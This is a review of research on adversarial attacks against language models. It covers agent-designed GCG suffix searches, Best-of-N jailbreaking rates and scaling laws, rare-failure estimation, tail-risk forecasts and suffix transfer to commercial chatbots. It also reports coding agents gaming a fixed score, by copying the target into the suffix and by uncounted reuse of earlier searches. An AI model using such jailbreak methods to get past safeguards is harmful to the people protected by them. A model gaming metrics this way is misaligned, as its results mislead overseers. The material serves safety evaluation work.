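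The averages also give a rough idea of how much search has improved since 2023 and who improved it. The best published program with its original settings averaged 3.23. Of the total drop from 4.43 to 1.85, human researchers account for 1.20, automatic tuning for another 0.72 and the agent for the last 0.66. (Only seven of the published programs beat plain GCG on this test without tuning. Some of the others may rely on features designed for breaking refusals, which Panfilov and colleagues removed to make the comparison fair.)

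### A test on a hardened model

Random tokens are an artificial goal, so Panfilov and colleagues also tried the programs on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in documents it reads. For each of 50 tasks, the program searched for a suffix that would make the model output a specific harmless word. With a budget of 10¹⁸ operations against the 70-billion-parameter version, the best agent-written programs succeeded on 100% of the tasks and the best tuned published program on 82%. In the March version of the paper, the best published program had succeeded on only 56%, so the agent's lead has shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18.

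In this test, the larger model was no harder to attack. The version with 8 billion parameters had a budget of 10¹⁷ operations. The larger version had about nine times as many parameters and ten times the budget, which allowed about the same number of evaluations. Claude's best program succeeded on 84% of tasks on the smaller version, less than on the larger one. The comparison is imperfect because Panfilov and colleagues ran the larger model with its weights rounded to four bits.

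The 100% success rate also depends on how the program entered the suffixes. It passed token numbers straight to the model, and some token sequences change when converted to text and back. An attacker who could only type into a chat window might therefore succeed less often.

Agents also outperformed published programs against an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

### Where the gains came from

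Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agent's programs. The agent mostly combined parts of published programs, and more than half of its versions changed only the settings. Its new ideas were mainly a few methods for getting a stuck search moving again.

Without the library of earlier programs, the agent's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which is worse than the 1.41 that the tuner got by adjusting the settings of a published program. A second agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, independently combined the same published parts as Claude and differed only in the settings. This suggests that the literature already contained the parts for a very good combination that nobody had tried.

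The results also depended on which agent wrote the program. On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, Kimi's program reached 0.24, about the same as Claude's. GPT-5.5's program reached 2.10, hardly better than the tuned baseline, and GLM-5.1's reached 3.64, worse than the baseline. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which a coding agent edits an attack program and keeps the changes that raise a fixed score.

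An agent can improve a fixed score by taking shortcuts, and using random targets did not fully prevent this. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 produced a program that copied the target into the starting suffix. This program had the lowest loss of any on new random targets, 0.04, but did worse than the tuned baseline on Meta-SecAlign. Panfilov and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. In another run, Claude switched to starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The operations used to find that suffix no longer counted towards the budget, so the training loss fell, but the programs did no better on new cases.

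Operation counts in general can miss past computation. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a list of ready-made attack strings would count as using zero operations. The budget of 10¹⁷ operations likewise excludes the computation used to develop the program. A hundred experiments at that budget take at least 10¹⁹ operations, not counting the agent's own computation. But the program only has to be developed once, and anyone who uses it afterwards needs only the computation for their own search.

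### Transferable programs and transferable suffixes

A search program takes a model and a target and returns a suffix. The program transfers if it can find a good suffix when run on a new model, while the suffix transfers if it works on the new model without further search. *Claudini* demonstrates the first kind of transfer, which is what Panfilov and colleagues mean when they write that their attacks transfer. They ran new searches directly on Meta-SecAlign and searched for a separate suffix for each of the 50 tasks, so they did not test whether a suffix transfers to another model or whether one suffix is universal across tasks.

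Running M on a new model requires that model's weights and another search. Better versions of such programs therefore mainly make open models easier to attack, while giving developers of closed models a stronger way to test their own. By contrast, attackers can use a transferable suffix against closed models too.

A stronger search program reaches a lower loss on the source model, but it may do so by exploiting quirks that no other model shares. A program that fits the source model less closely could therefore, in principle, produce suffixes that transfer better.

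Search programs can also stay useful longer than ready-made strings. A developer who learns of a particular suffix can block it or train the model to refuse it, and Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made strings are short-lived for this reason. A search program can still find another suffix after one is blocked, as long as others exist and the opponent has the resources to run the search.

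## Rare outputs whose natural probability was measured

The GCG experiments measured how often a search succeeds, but not how often the failures it finds would occur in ordinary use. Both numbers are needed for the same event to tell how its rarity relates to how much searching it takes to find. Wu and Hilton obtained both, with a measured probability for every event they tested. Their setup is less realistic, because the models are tiny and the "failure" is only a particular next token, such as "tree".

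The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose term for estimating probabilities too small to detect by random sampling is low probability estimation. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure, perhaps even one that no tester has triggered.

### Events of known probability

Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that they specified exactly. One consists of random hexadecimal characters, another of random English words, and another of "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capitals and punctuation. A program draws the token at each position independently, so even the English inputs are incoherent. The probability of any input is the product of its token probabilities.

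With greedy decoding, the natural probability of a target token t is the share of inputs from the distribution D for which the model outputs t. Wu and Hilton ran models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the output. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Each estimator then had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain random sampling would have about a 50% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a 1 in 15,000 chance for a token of probability 10⁻⁹.

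The reference values are uncertain for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that a probability of 10⁻⁹ is estimated from about four occurrences, which gives a standard error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷ the error is under 5%. The estimators being tested are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the uncertainty in the reference values matters mainly when comparing estimators of similar accuracy.

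### Importance sampling

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under D. (This is not the elicitation probability of Jones and colleagues, which concerned chance in the reply.) Let 1[M(x) = t] equal 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. The natural probability is a sum over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing by any other distribution q leaves it unchanged:

Pr = Σₓ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = Σₓ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]

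The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q. So a program can sample from a q that favours the rare event, give each input that produces t the weight p(x)/q(x), give every other input zero, and take the mean. The result is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every input that produces t. The ideal q would draw only those inputs, in proportion to their probability under p, but building it would require already knowing which inputs they are.

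Suppose an input has three positions, each filled from 100 equally likely tokens, and the model outputs t only on *ka ka ka*, so the natural probability of t is 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that q chooses *ka* half the time at each position and splits the other half equally among the remaining 99 tokens. On average, one draw in eight from q is a hit, and each hit has a weight of 10⁻⁶ divided by 1/8, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. If 80 draws produce 10 hits, the estimate is 10 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ / 80 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the natural probability. Eighty draws from the natural distribution would almost certainly have produced no hits.

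The method is unreliable if q gives too little probability to part of the failure region. Suppose the model also outputs t on *lo lo lo*, so that the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Only about one run in 97,000 would sample this second input from q, and that run would return an estimate of nearly 0.1. The estimator is still correct on average, but all the other runs would return about 10⁻⁶, half the true value.

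An attacker would not care about this error, since *ka ka ka* is enough to make the model fail. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) similarly distinguishes an attack, which needs only one input, from an estimate, which needs samples that cover the failure region broadly and avoid the huge weights that come from concentrating on a small part of it.

### Two ways to search the inputs

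Wu and Hilton built q from the model's gradients in two ways. Both use the target token's logit, which is the raw score the model gives that token before turning scores into probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but changes the odds at each one. If sᵢ(v) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to placing token v at position i, the new odds are

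qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

The temperature T sets how far q moves from the natural distribution. If one token's score is 2T above another's, q raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of e², about 7.4. The method works when each token adds to the logit separately, but fails when the logit depends on a combination of tokens, for example if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match.

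Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs, using the distribution q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit. This distribution is hard to sample from directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a random position and uses the gradient there to draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the logit. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run.

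Wu and Hilton adapted this step from GCG. GCG tests hundreds of replacements and takes the best, so it moves toward a single good string. MHIS has to sample from the whole region where q is high, so it sometimes accepts a worse input and sometimes rejects a better one.

### An estimate without an example

Unlike both searches, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activation vector just before the final step that produces the logits. It then whitens these vectors, changing coordinates so that their components are uncorrelated, and splits each one into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. Finally, it combines every a with every b, including pairs from different inputs, and calculates the share of the n² combinations that would make t the top token.

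Pairing each a with each b from 65,536 inputs gives 2³² combinations, which equals the number of Wu and Hilton's reference samples, and a sorting method avoids checking them one by one. The chosen direction should make a and b contribute about equally to the output. If the output's natural probability is r, each part then only needs a value that occurs with probability of about √r. For r = 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 in 100,000, so a sample of 65,536 should contain about two such values of each part.

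The weak point is the assumption that a and b are independent. Suppose four inputs have the (a, b) pairs (4, 2), (2, 4), (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the model outputs the target when a + b is at least 8. None of the four inputs reaches 8, but one of the 16 ways to pair an a value with a b value does (4 + 4), so the estimate is 1/16. Although a and b are uncorrelated in these data, b is always 2 when a is at its highest. If that pattern holds generally, the model never outputs the target, and the true probability is 0.

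### The ranking, and how the scoring affected it

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r/e − ln(r/e) − 1, where r is the true probability and e is the estimate. The loss penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

Some searches returned estimates of zero, because importance sampling averages the weights of its hits and gives zero when it finds none, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁶ or 0. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates x through a curve, axᶜ + b, whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities. The constant b makes every zero estimate positive, which keeps the scores finite.

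After this correction, both searches beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and that method barely beat giving every token the same constant. ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, which ARC attributes to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models. The results also varied a lot between input distributions.

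Parulekar and Liu object that nobody could fit such a curve in practice, because it requires the very probabilities one is trying to estimate. They replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero:

B(r, e) = ∫ᵣᵉ (s − r)(s + ε)^(−α) ds

The small constant ε caps the penalty for an estimate of zero, and α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor are penalized almost equally. At α = 2, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from ε. Each result is multiplied by r^(α−2) so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty on a rare token as on a more common one.

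### Sampling activations in stages

Parulekar and Liu also introduced their own estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Like QLD, it works on final-layer activations, so it doesn't have to search for a real input. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 ordinary activations, then moves 2,000 artificial ones towards the target in stages and multiplies the survival rates from each stage to estimate the probability.

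At each stage, the program measures how far the target's logit lies below the highest other logit, keeps about the best 40% of the population, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would put a copy back below the current threshold. If 40% survive each time, it takes about 23 stages to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions. Lower is better, and the two halves use different scales.

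| Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Errors in both directions cost about the same (α = 1.5)* | | | | |
| One layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Two layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Four layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| *Underestimates cost much more (α = 2)* | | | | |
| One layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

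When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS does clearly better than QLD on two models and about as well on the third, where the hexadecimal distribution accounts for most of its loss. When underestimates are penalized heavily, QLD does better on all three models because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. An auditor would therefore prefer QLD if the main concern is missing a catastrophe, and GA-AMLS if false alarms have to be limited. For tokens seen at least 2,000 times in the reference sample, however, QLD was also better under equal penalties on the two-layer and four-layer models.

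QLD now beats both searches, reversing the earlier ranking, partly because the correction curve is missing. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD program, which improved its results, and the table does not separate the two effects. GA-AMLS used far more computation than the other methods. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. The two searches might have found more targets if they had run as long as GA-AMLS.

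The losses are large in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, an error by a factor of 100 gives a loss of about 16, and every average in the upper half of the table is higher. Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token would do better, because all the true values in this test lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, within a factor of 100 of the guess. That guess isn't a rival method, because it requires knowing how the test set was built. After Wu and Hilton's correction, the searches and QLD beat the best constant, so their estimates do carry information about which tokens are rarer, but a raw estimate can be off by several powers of ten.

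GA-AMLS also depends on an assumption about activations more extreme than any in its sample. Parulekar and Liu varied the tails of the fitted distribution and tested 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model. The share of estimates that were too low by a factor of 1,000 or more was 92% with a normal distribution, 8% with the tails used in the main experiments, and 0% with the heaviest tails. They chose their settings using more common tokens, whose probabilities can be measured by sampling, but those settings may not suit the rarest tokens. An artificial activation may also be one that no input could produce.

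### What a failed search tells us

ITGIS found some of these rare events with far less compute than random sampling would usually need. On one distribution, it had the lowest loss of all four methods on the two-layer model at α = 1.5, which required finding inputs for many of the targets.

Other events escaped the search, and not only the rarest. At α = 2, a zero for a token of probability 10⁻⁹ costs about 3,000, and a zero for one of probability 10⁻⁵ costs about 30 million. MHIS had an average loss of 1.62 million on one distribution for the one-layer model. An average that high is possible only if it missed, or vastly underestimated, at least one token with a probability above 5 × 10⁻⁷. A few million random samples would probably have turned that token up. (The same arithmetic shows that zeros on a mere 1% of tokens could produce the averages of around 300,000 in the table, so these figures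 are no measure of how often the searches failed.)

An unsuccessful search is, in one respect, weaker evidence that failures are rare than unsuccessful random sampling is. If 65,536 random inputs from D produce no failure, the natural probability is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. The same number of inputs drawn from q without a failure shows only that failures are rare under q. They could be much more common under D, among inputs that the gradient led the search away from.

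Even a long search can miss an input that someone else could supply at once. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critical essay by a former ARC researcher, discusses an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The probability of the factors appearing naturally is astronomically small, and a search would have to factor the number to find them, but anyone who already knew them could trigger the failure with a single prompt.

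### From single tokens to whole replies

The models in these experiments have at most four layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Parulekar and Liu say they have not tested whether their results hold at modern scale. ARC notes that a single bad token is also an unrealistic danger, since a developer could block it. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and the tokens in real prompts are not drawn independently.

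Two later methods handle complete replies from larger models, but for a fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in the reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. It draws replies from a version of the chat model altered internally to make harmful answers more likely, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples. The comparison is a weak test for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, because the brute-force sample would usually contain no harmful answers.

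*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. The method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy partial replies that seem to be heading towards the behaviour and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weight given to each reply so that the total probability stays the same. The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average however the partial replies are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. If no finished reply shows the behaviour, the estimate is again zero.

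Realistic inputs remain the harder problem. ARC hopes to estimate probabilities from a model's internal structure, without finding any failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Anyone who knew this could estimate the total probability, 10⁻¹⁸, from about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸.

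The critical essay disputes the assumption of independence. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, all three would appear together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, so the true probability could be many orders of magnitude larger. Even a perfect analysis of the model alone would not reveal this, because the correlation is a fact about the users that the model's weights need not contain.

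## Random variation repeated many times, and forecasts of rare failures

A cruder way to find failures than following a gradient is to change a request at random, send it, and repeat until the model complies. The results of earlier tries determine only when to stop, not how to change the request next. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that this method got the leading models of the time to comply with half or more of the requests they tried.

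### Up to 10,000 versions of a request

Their program scrambles letters inside words, capitalizes letters at random and occasionally replaces a character, while keeping the request readable. They sent up to 10,000 such versions of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. A language model judged every reply, and people checked the ones it flagged. The table gives success rates in per cent and the total cost, which includes the judge:

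| Target model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost of 100 tries | Cost of 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 74 | 89 | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 63 | 78 | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 30 | 50 | $34 | $3,428 |

A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The later conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the method also jailbroke OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

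Some of this success came from randomness in the replies, since the models ran at temperature 1, but most came from the random changes to the input. On these three models, varying the text produced a success rate between 3.5 and 22 times as high as resending the unchanged request 500 times. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the success rate by between 1 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

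The successful prompts were unreliable, however. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again at temperature 1, they got another harmful reply only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found no pattern connecting the changes that worked with the content of the request. An attacker who gets a harmful reply to one request this way therefore has to search again for the next, whereas a universal suffix can be reused across requests.

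### Where the power law comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N tries, ASR(N), roughly follows

−log ASR(N) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.89 after 100 tries, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so it falls by nearly half with each tenfold increase. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They came out too low for the models that broke most often.

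The slow decline is puzzling at first. If each try on a given request succeeds with probability p, then all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. At p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the puzzle by the differences between requests. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then

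∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

which is a power law, although every single request follows an exponential. The easy requests break early, and the average increasingly depends on the very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that an exponent b requires a density of requests proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law, and they attribute this to its lack of very hard requests: every one of them broke within the budget.

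Because the spread of p determines the whole curve, researchers can use a small sample of tries to predict the results of a large one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the results of 100 tries per request in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their forecast for 1,000 tries was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries increases. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

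*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. In experiments on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with random noise added to the embeddings instead of the characters, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after several hundred. A power law fitted to early tries therefore predicts too little success later, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low. Biroli's alternative assumes a roughly log-normal spread of p. On both models tested, it predicted the results of 10,000 tries from 100 tries better than the Beta distribution did. The labels were poor, since human checkers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's verdicts that a response was harmful, but Biroli's curve also did better with a stricter judge.

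The closest figures for 2026 models come from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested fixed ways of disguising a request's text. Roughly 50,000 attempts on each model produced 80 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 from Claude Fable 5, or 0.17% and 0.04%. These rates are per attempt, so they are much lower than the share of requests that would succeed at least once over many attempts. If each try on Opus 4.8 were independent and had a 0.17% chance of success for every request, 1,000 tries per request would draw a harmful reply to 82% of requests. The real share would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier requests.

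Repeating a fixed disguise a thousand times also wouldn't amount to a thousand different tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the draws differ, and recommends reporting how many distinct replies they produced. The low rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are good evidence that simple disguises have become weak, but they don't show how either model would respond to thousands of new random variations.

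### A line through the ten highest scores

The Best-of-N curves describe how many requests eventually get past the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues instead forecast how dangerous the worst of the many queries a deployed model receives will be. They start from each query's elicitation probability p(x), its chance of producing the behaviour being studied. This probability can be informative even if no failure has occurred, because one refused query may have p(x) = 10⁻¹² and another 10⁻³.

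The largest values matter most when risk is concentrated in a few queries. If only one query in a million is dangerous, a test on 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it. (Small values can add up too. A million queries with p(x) = 10⁻⁶ each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.)

To forecast the extremes, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

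A higher p gives a higher ψ, and the double logarithm spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near 0 or 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of this share approaches a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), has S = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

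Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 queries, so its ten highest scores cover the range from about one query in 100 to one in 1,000. The fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28, and it gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ at one in 100 and 10⁻⁴ at one in 1,000. Extending it gives the last three rows:

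| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 0.32 |

With this slope, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of the worst query's failure probability, from −8 to −4, −2, −1 and −½. The worst of the 1,000 test queries would fail about once in 10,000 replies, and the worst of a million would fail in about one reply in three. The forecast is sensitive to the line's position. If the line had passed through 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴ at one in 1,000, the forecast for one in 100,000 would drop from 0.1 to 0.011.

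### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and compared them with larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. Some queries asked for information about dangerous substances. In other tests, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, and the operator's instructions varied. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten:

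| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one particular harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of the harmful sentence at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. The probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, and errors on tiny probabilities can be large in relative terms. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. For the harmful sentences, the line forecast too low a probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is an advantage because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

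However, the tests covered increases of up to 1,000-fold in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 evaluation queries to a billion in deployment is a million-fold increase.

### When the queries come from somewhere else

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they warn that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues checked a similar forecast on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, but they split the paraphrases at random, so both sets again came from the same distribution.

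This assumption does not hold for a search. S(ψ) is a share of queries under one distribution, and n counts independent draws from it. On the invented line above, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.99 turns up about once in seven trillion draws. If a gradient search found one after 256,000 evaluations, the forecast could still be correct, because the search did not draw its inputs from that distribution. Conversely, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that finding extreme failures by search does not tell us how probable they are under a reference distribution of prompts.

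*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested how well the forecast works when such inputs are rare. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts carried suffixes that GCG had optimized to extract it. At that rate, about 87% of random evaluation sets of 44 prompts contain no optimized prompt, but about 94% of deployment sets of 891 contain at least one. When the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum also drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

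The forecast can fail even without an attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ by any amount in a large enough deployment. A developer therefore cannot justify the forecast by showing that test prompts resemble real ones on average.

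One remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow a line. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training used the same kinds of prompts as the test, so the result does not show whether forecasts would improve for a new kind of attack.

Even ordinary traffic is hard to reproduce in tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking with its later behaviour, and traced a large part of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Public benchmarks are even less like ordinary traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found that benchmark prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled ordinary chatbot traffic. They might be closer to real attack traffic, but there is no large public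 collection of such traffic to compare them with.

### The cost of random tries and of gradient search

Random variation needs much less access than GCG, and a forecast needs a different kind of information from either:

| | Random variation | GCG | Tail forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Replies only | Weights and gradients | Token probabilities, or many replies per query |
| Amount | Up to 10,000 tries per request | 256,000 candidates per request | 100 to 1,000 queries in the tests above |
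| Signal | Yes-or-no verdict on each reply | Numerical loss for each candidate | Elicitation probability of each query |
| Product | A harmful reply | A suffix, sometimes universal | An estimate, with no failing input |

Hughes and colleagues did not compare their method's compute with that of gradient search, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each random try uses 100 prompt tokens and 200 reply tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 10,000 tries then take about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly an eighth of the 3.6 × 10¹⁷ for a GCG search on one request. This estimate leaves out the judge, which can cost more to run than the target model. The judge accounted for 95% of the bill for the two cheapest models in the Best-of-N experiments. GCG needs no judge during the search.

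Random variation also takes about the same amount of computation for every new request, whereas a universal suffix can be reused. But of the two methods, outsiders can run only random variation against a closed model.

If neither method succeeds, the money spent is only a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports lower bounds for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because its tests found no attack that worked on more than 75% of requests in any area of misuse. The true cost could be slightly higher than the bound or, according to the leaderboard's methodology, unlimited.

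## Tests of transfer from one model to another

If suffixes optimized on open models transferred reliably, developers of closed models would gain little protection from keeping their weights secret. Zou and colleagues reported high transfer rates to several commercial chatbots in 2023, and two later papers seem to pull in opposite directions. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found almost no transfer to several open models. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found a lot of it, even from suffixes optimized on one model for a single request. (The "universal" in the 2024 title refers to working across models, which is transfer.)

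### The 2023 rates on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for this test. Two came from searches on two sizes of Vicuna, with different random seeds. The third came from a search that added two sizes of Guanaco. They also joined the three into one long suffix. The table gives success rates in per cent on 388 requests that the searches had not used:

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
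|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A plain instruction to begin affirmatively | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Long joined suffix | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any success among the four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

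(The paper's running text gives slightly higher figures for the last row, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

The table shows that transfer occurs. A single string optimized on small open models raised GPT-3.5's compliance from 1.8% to 47.4%, but Claude 2 complied with only seven of 388 requests (1.8%). The harmful Claude 2 reply that Zou and colleagues display also needed a hand-written word game before the request.

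It is harder to say why a suffix transferred. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. The attack success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when the search also included Guanaco, but only one search did so, and chance may explain part of the increase.

### Counting any success

The last row of the table measures something different from the rows above it. For that row, Zou and colleagues tried up to four suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. The resulting rates are a fair measure of what someone with four attempts could do, but no single suffix reached them.

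Extra attempts add more when the suffixes succeed on different requests. On GPT-3.5, the long suffix worked on 79.6% of requests, and trying the other three added only 7 percentage points. On PaLM-2, the best single suffix worked on 36.1% of requests and at least one of the four worked on 66.0%, so the suffixes must have worked on rather different sets of requests.

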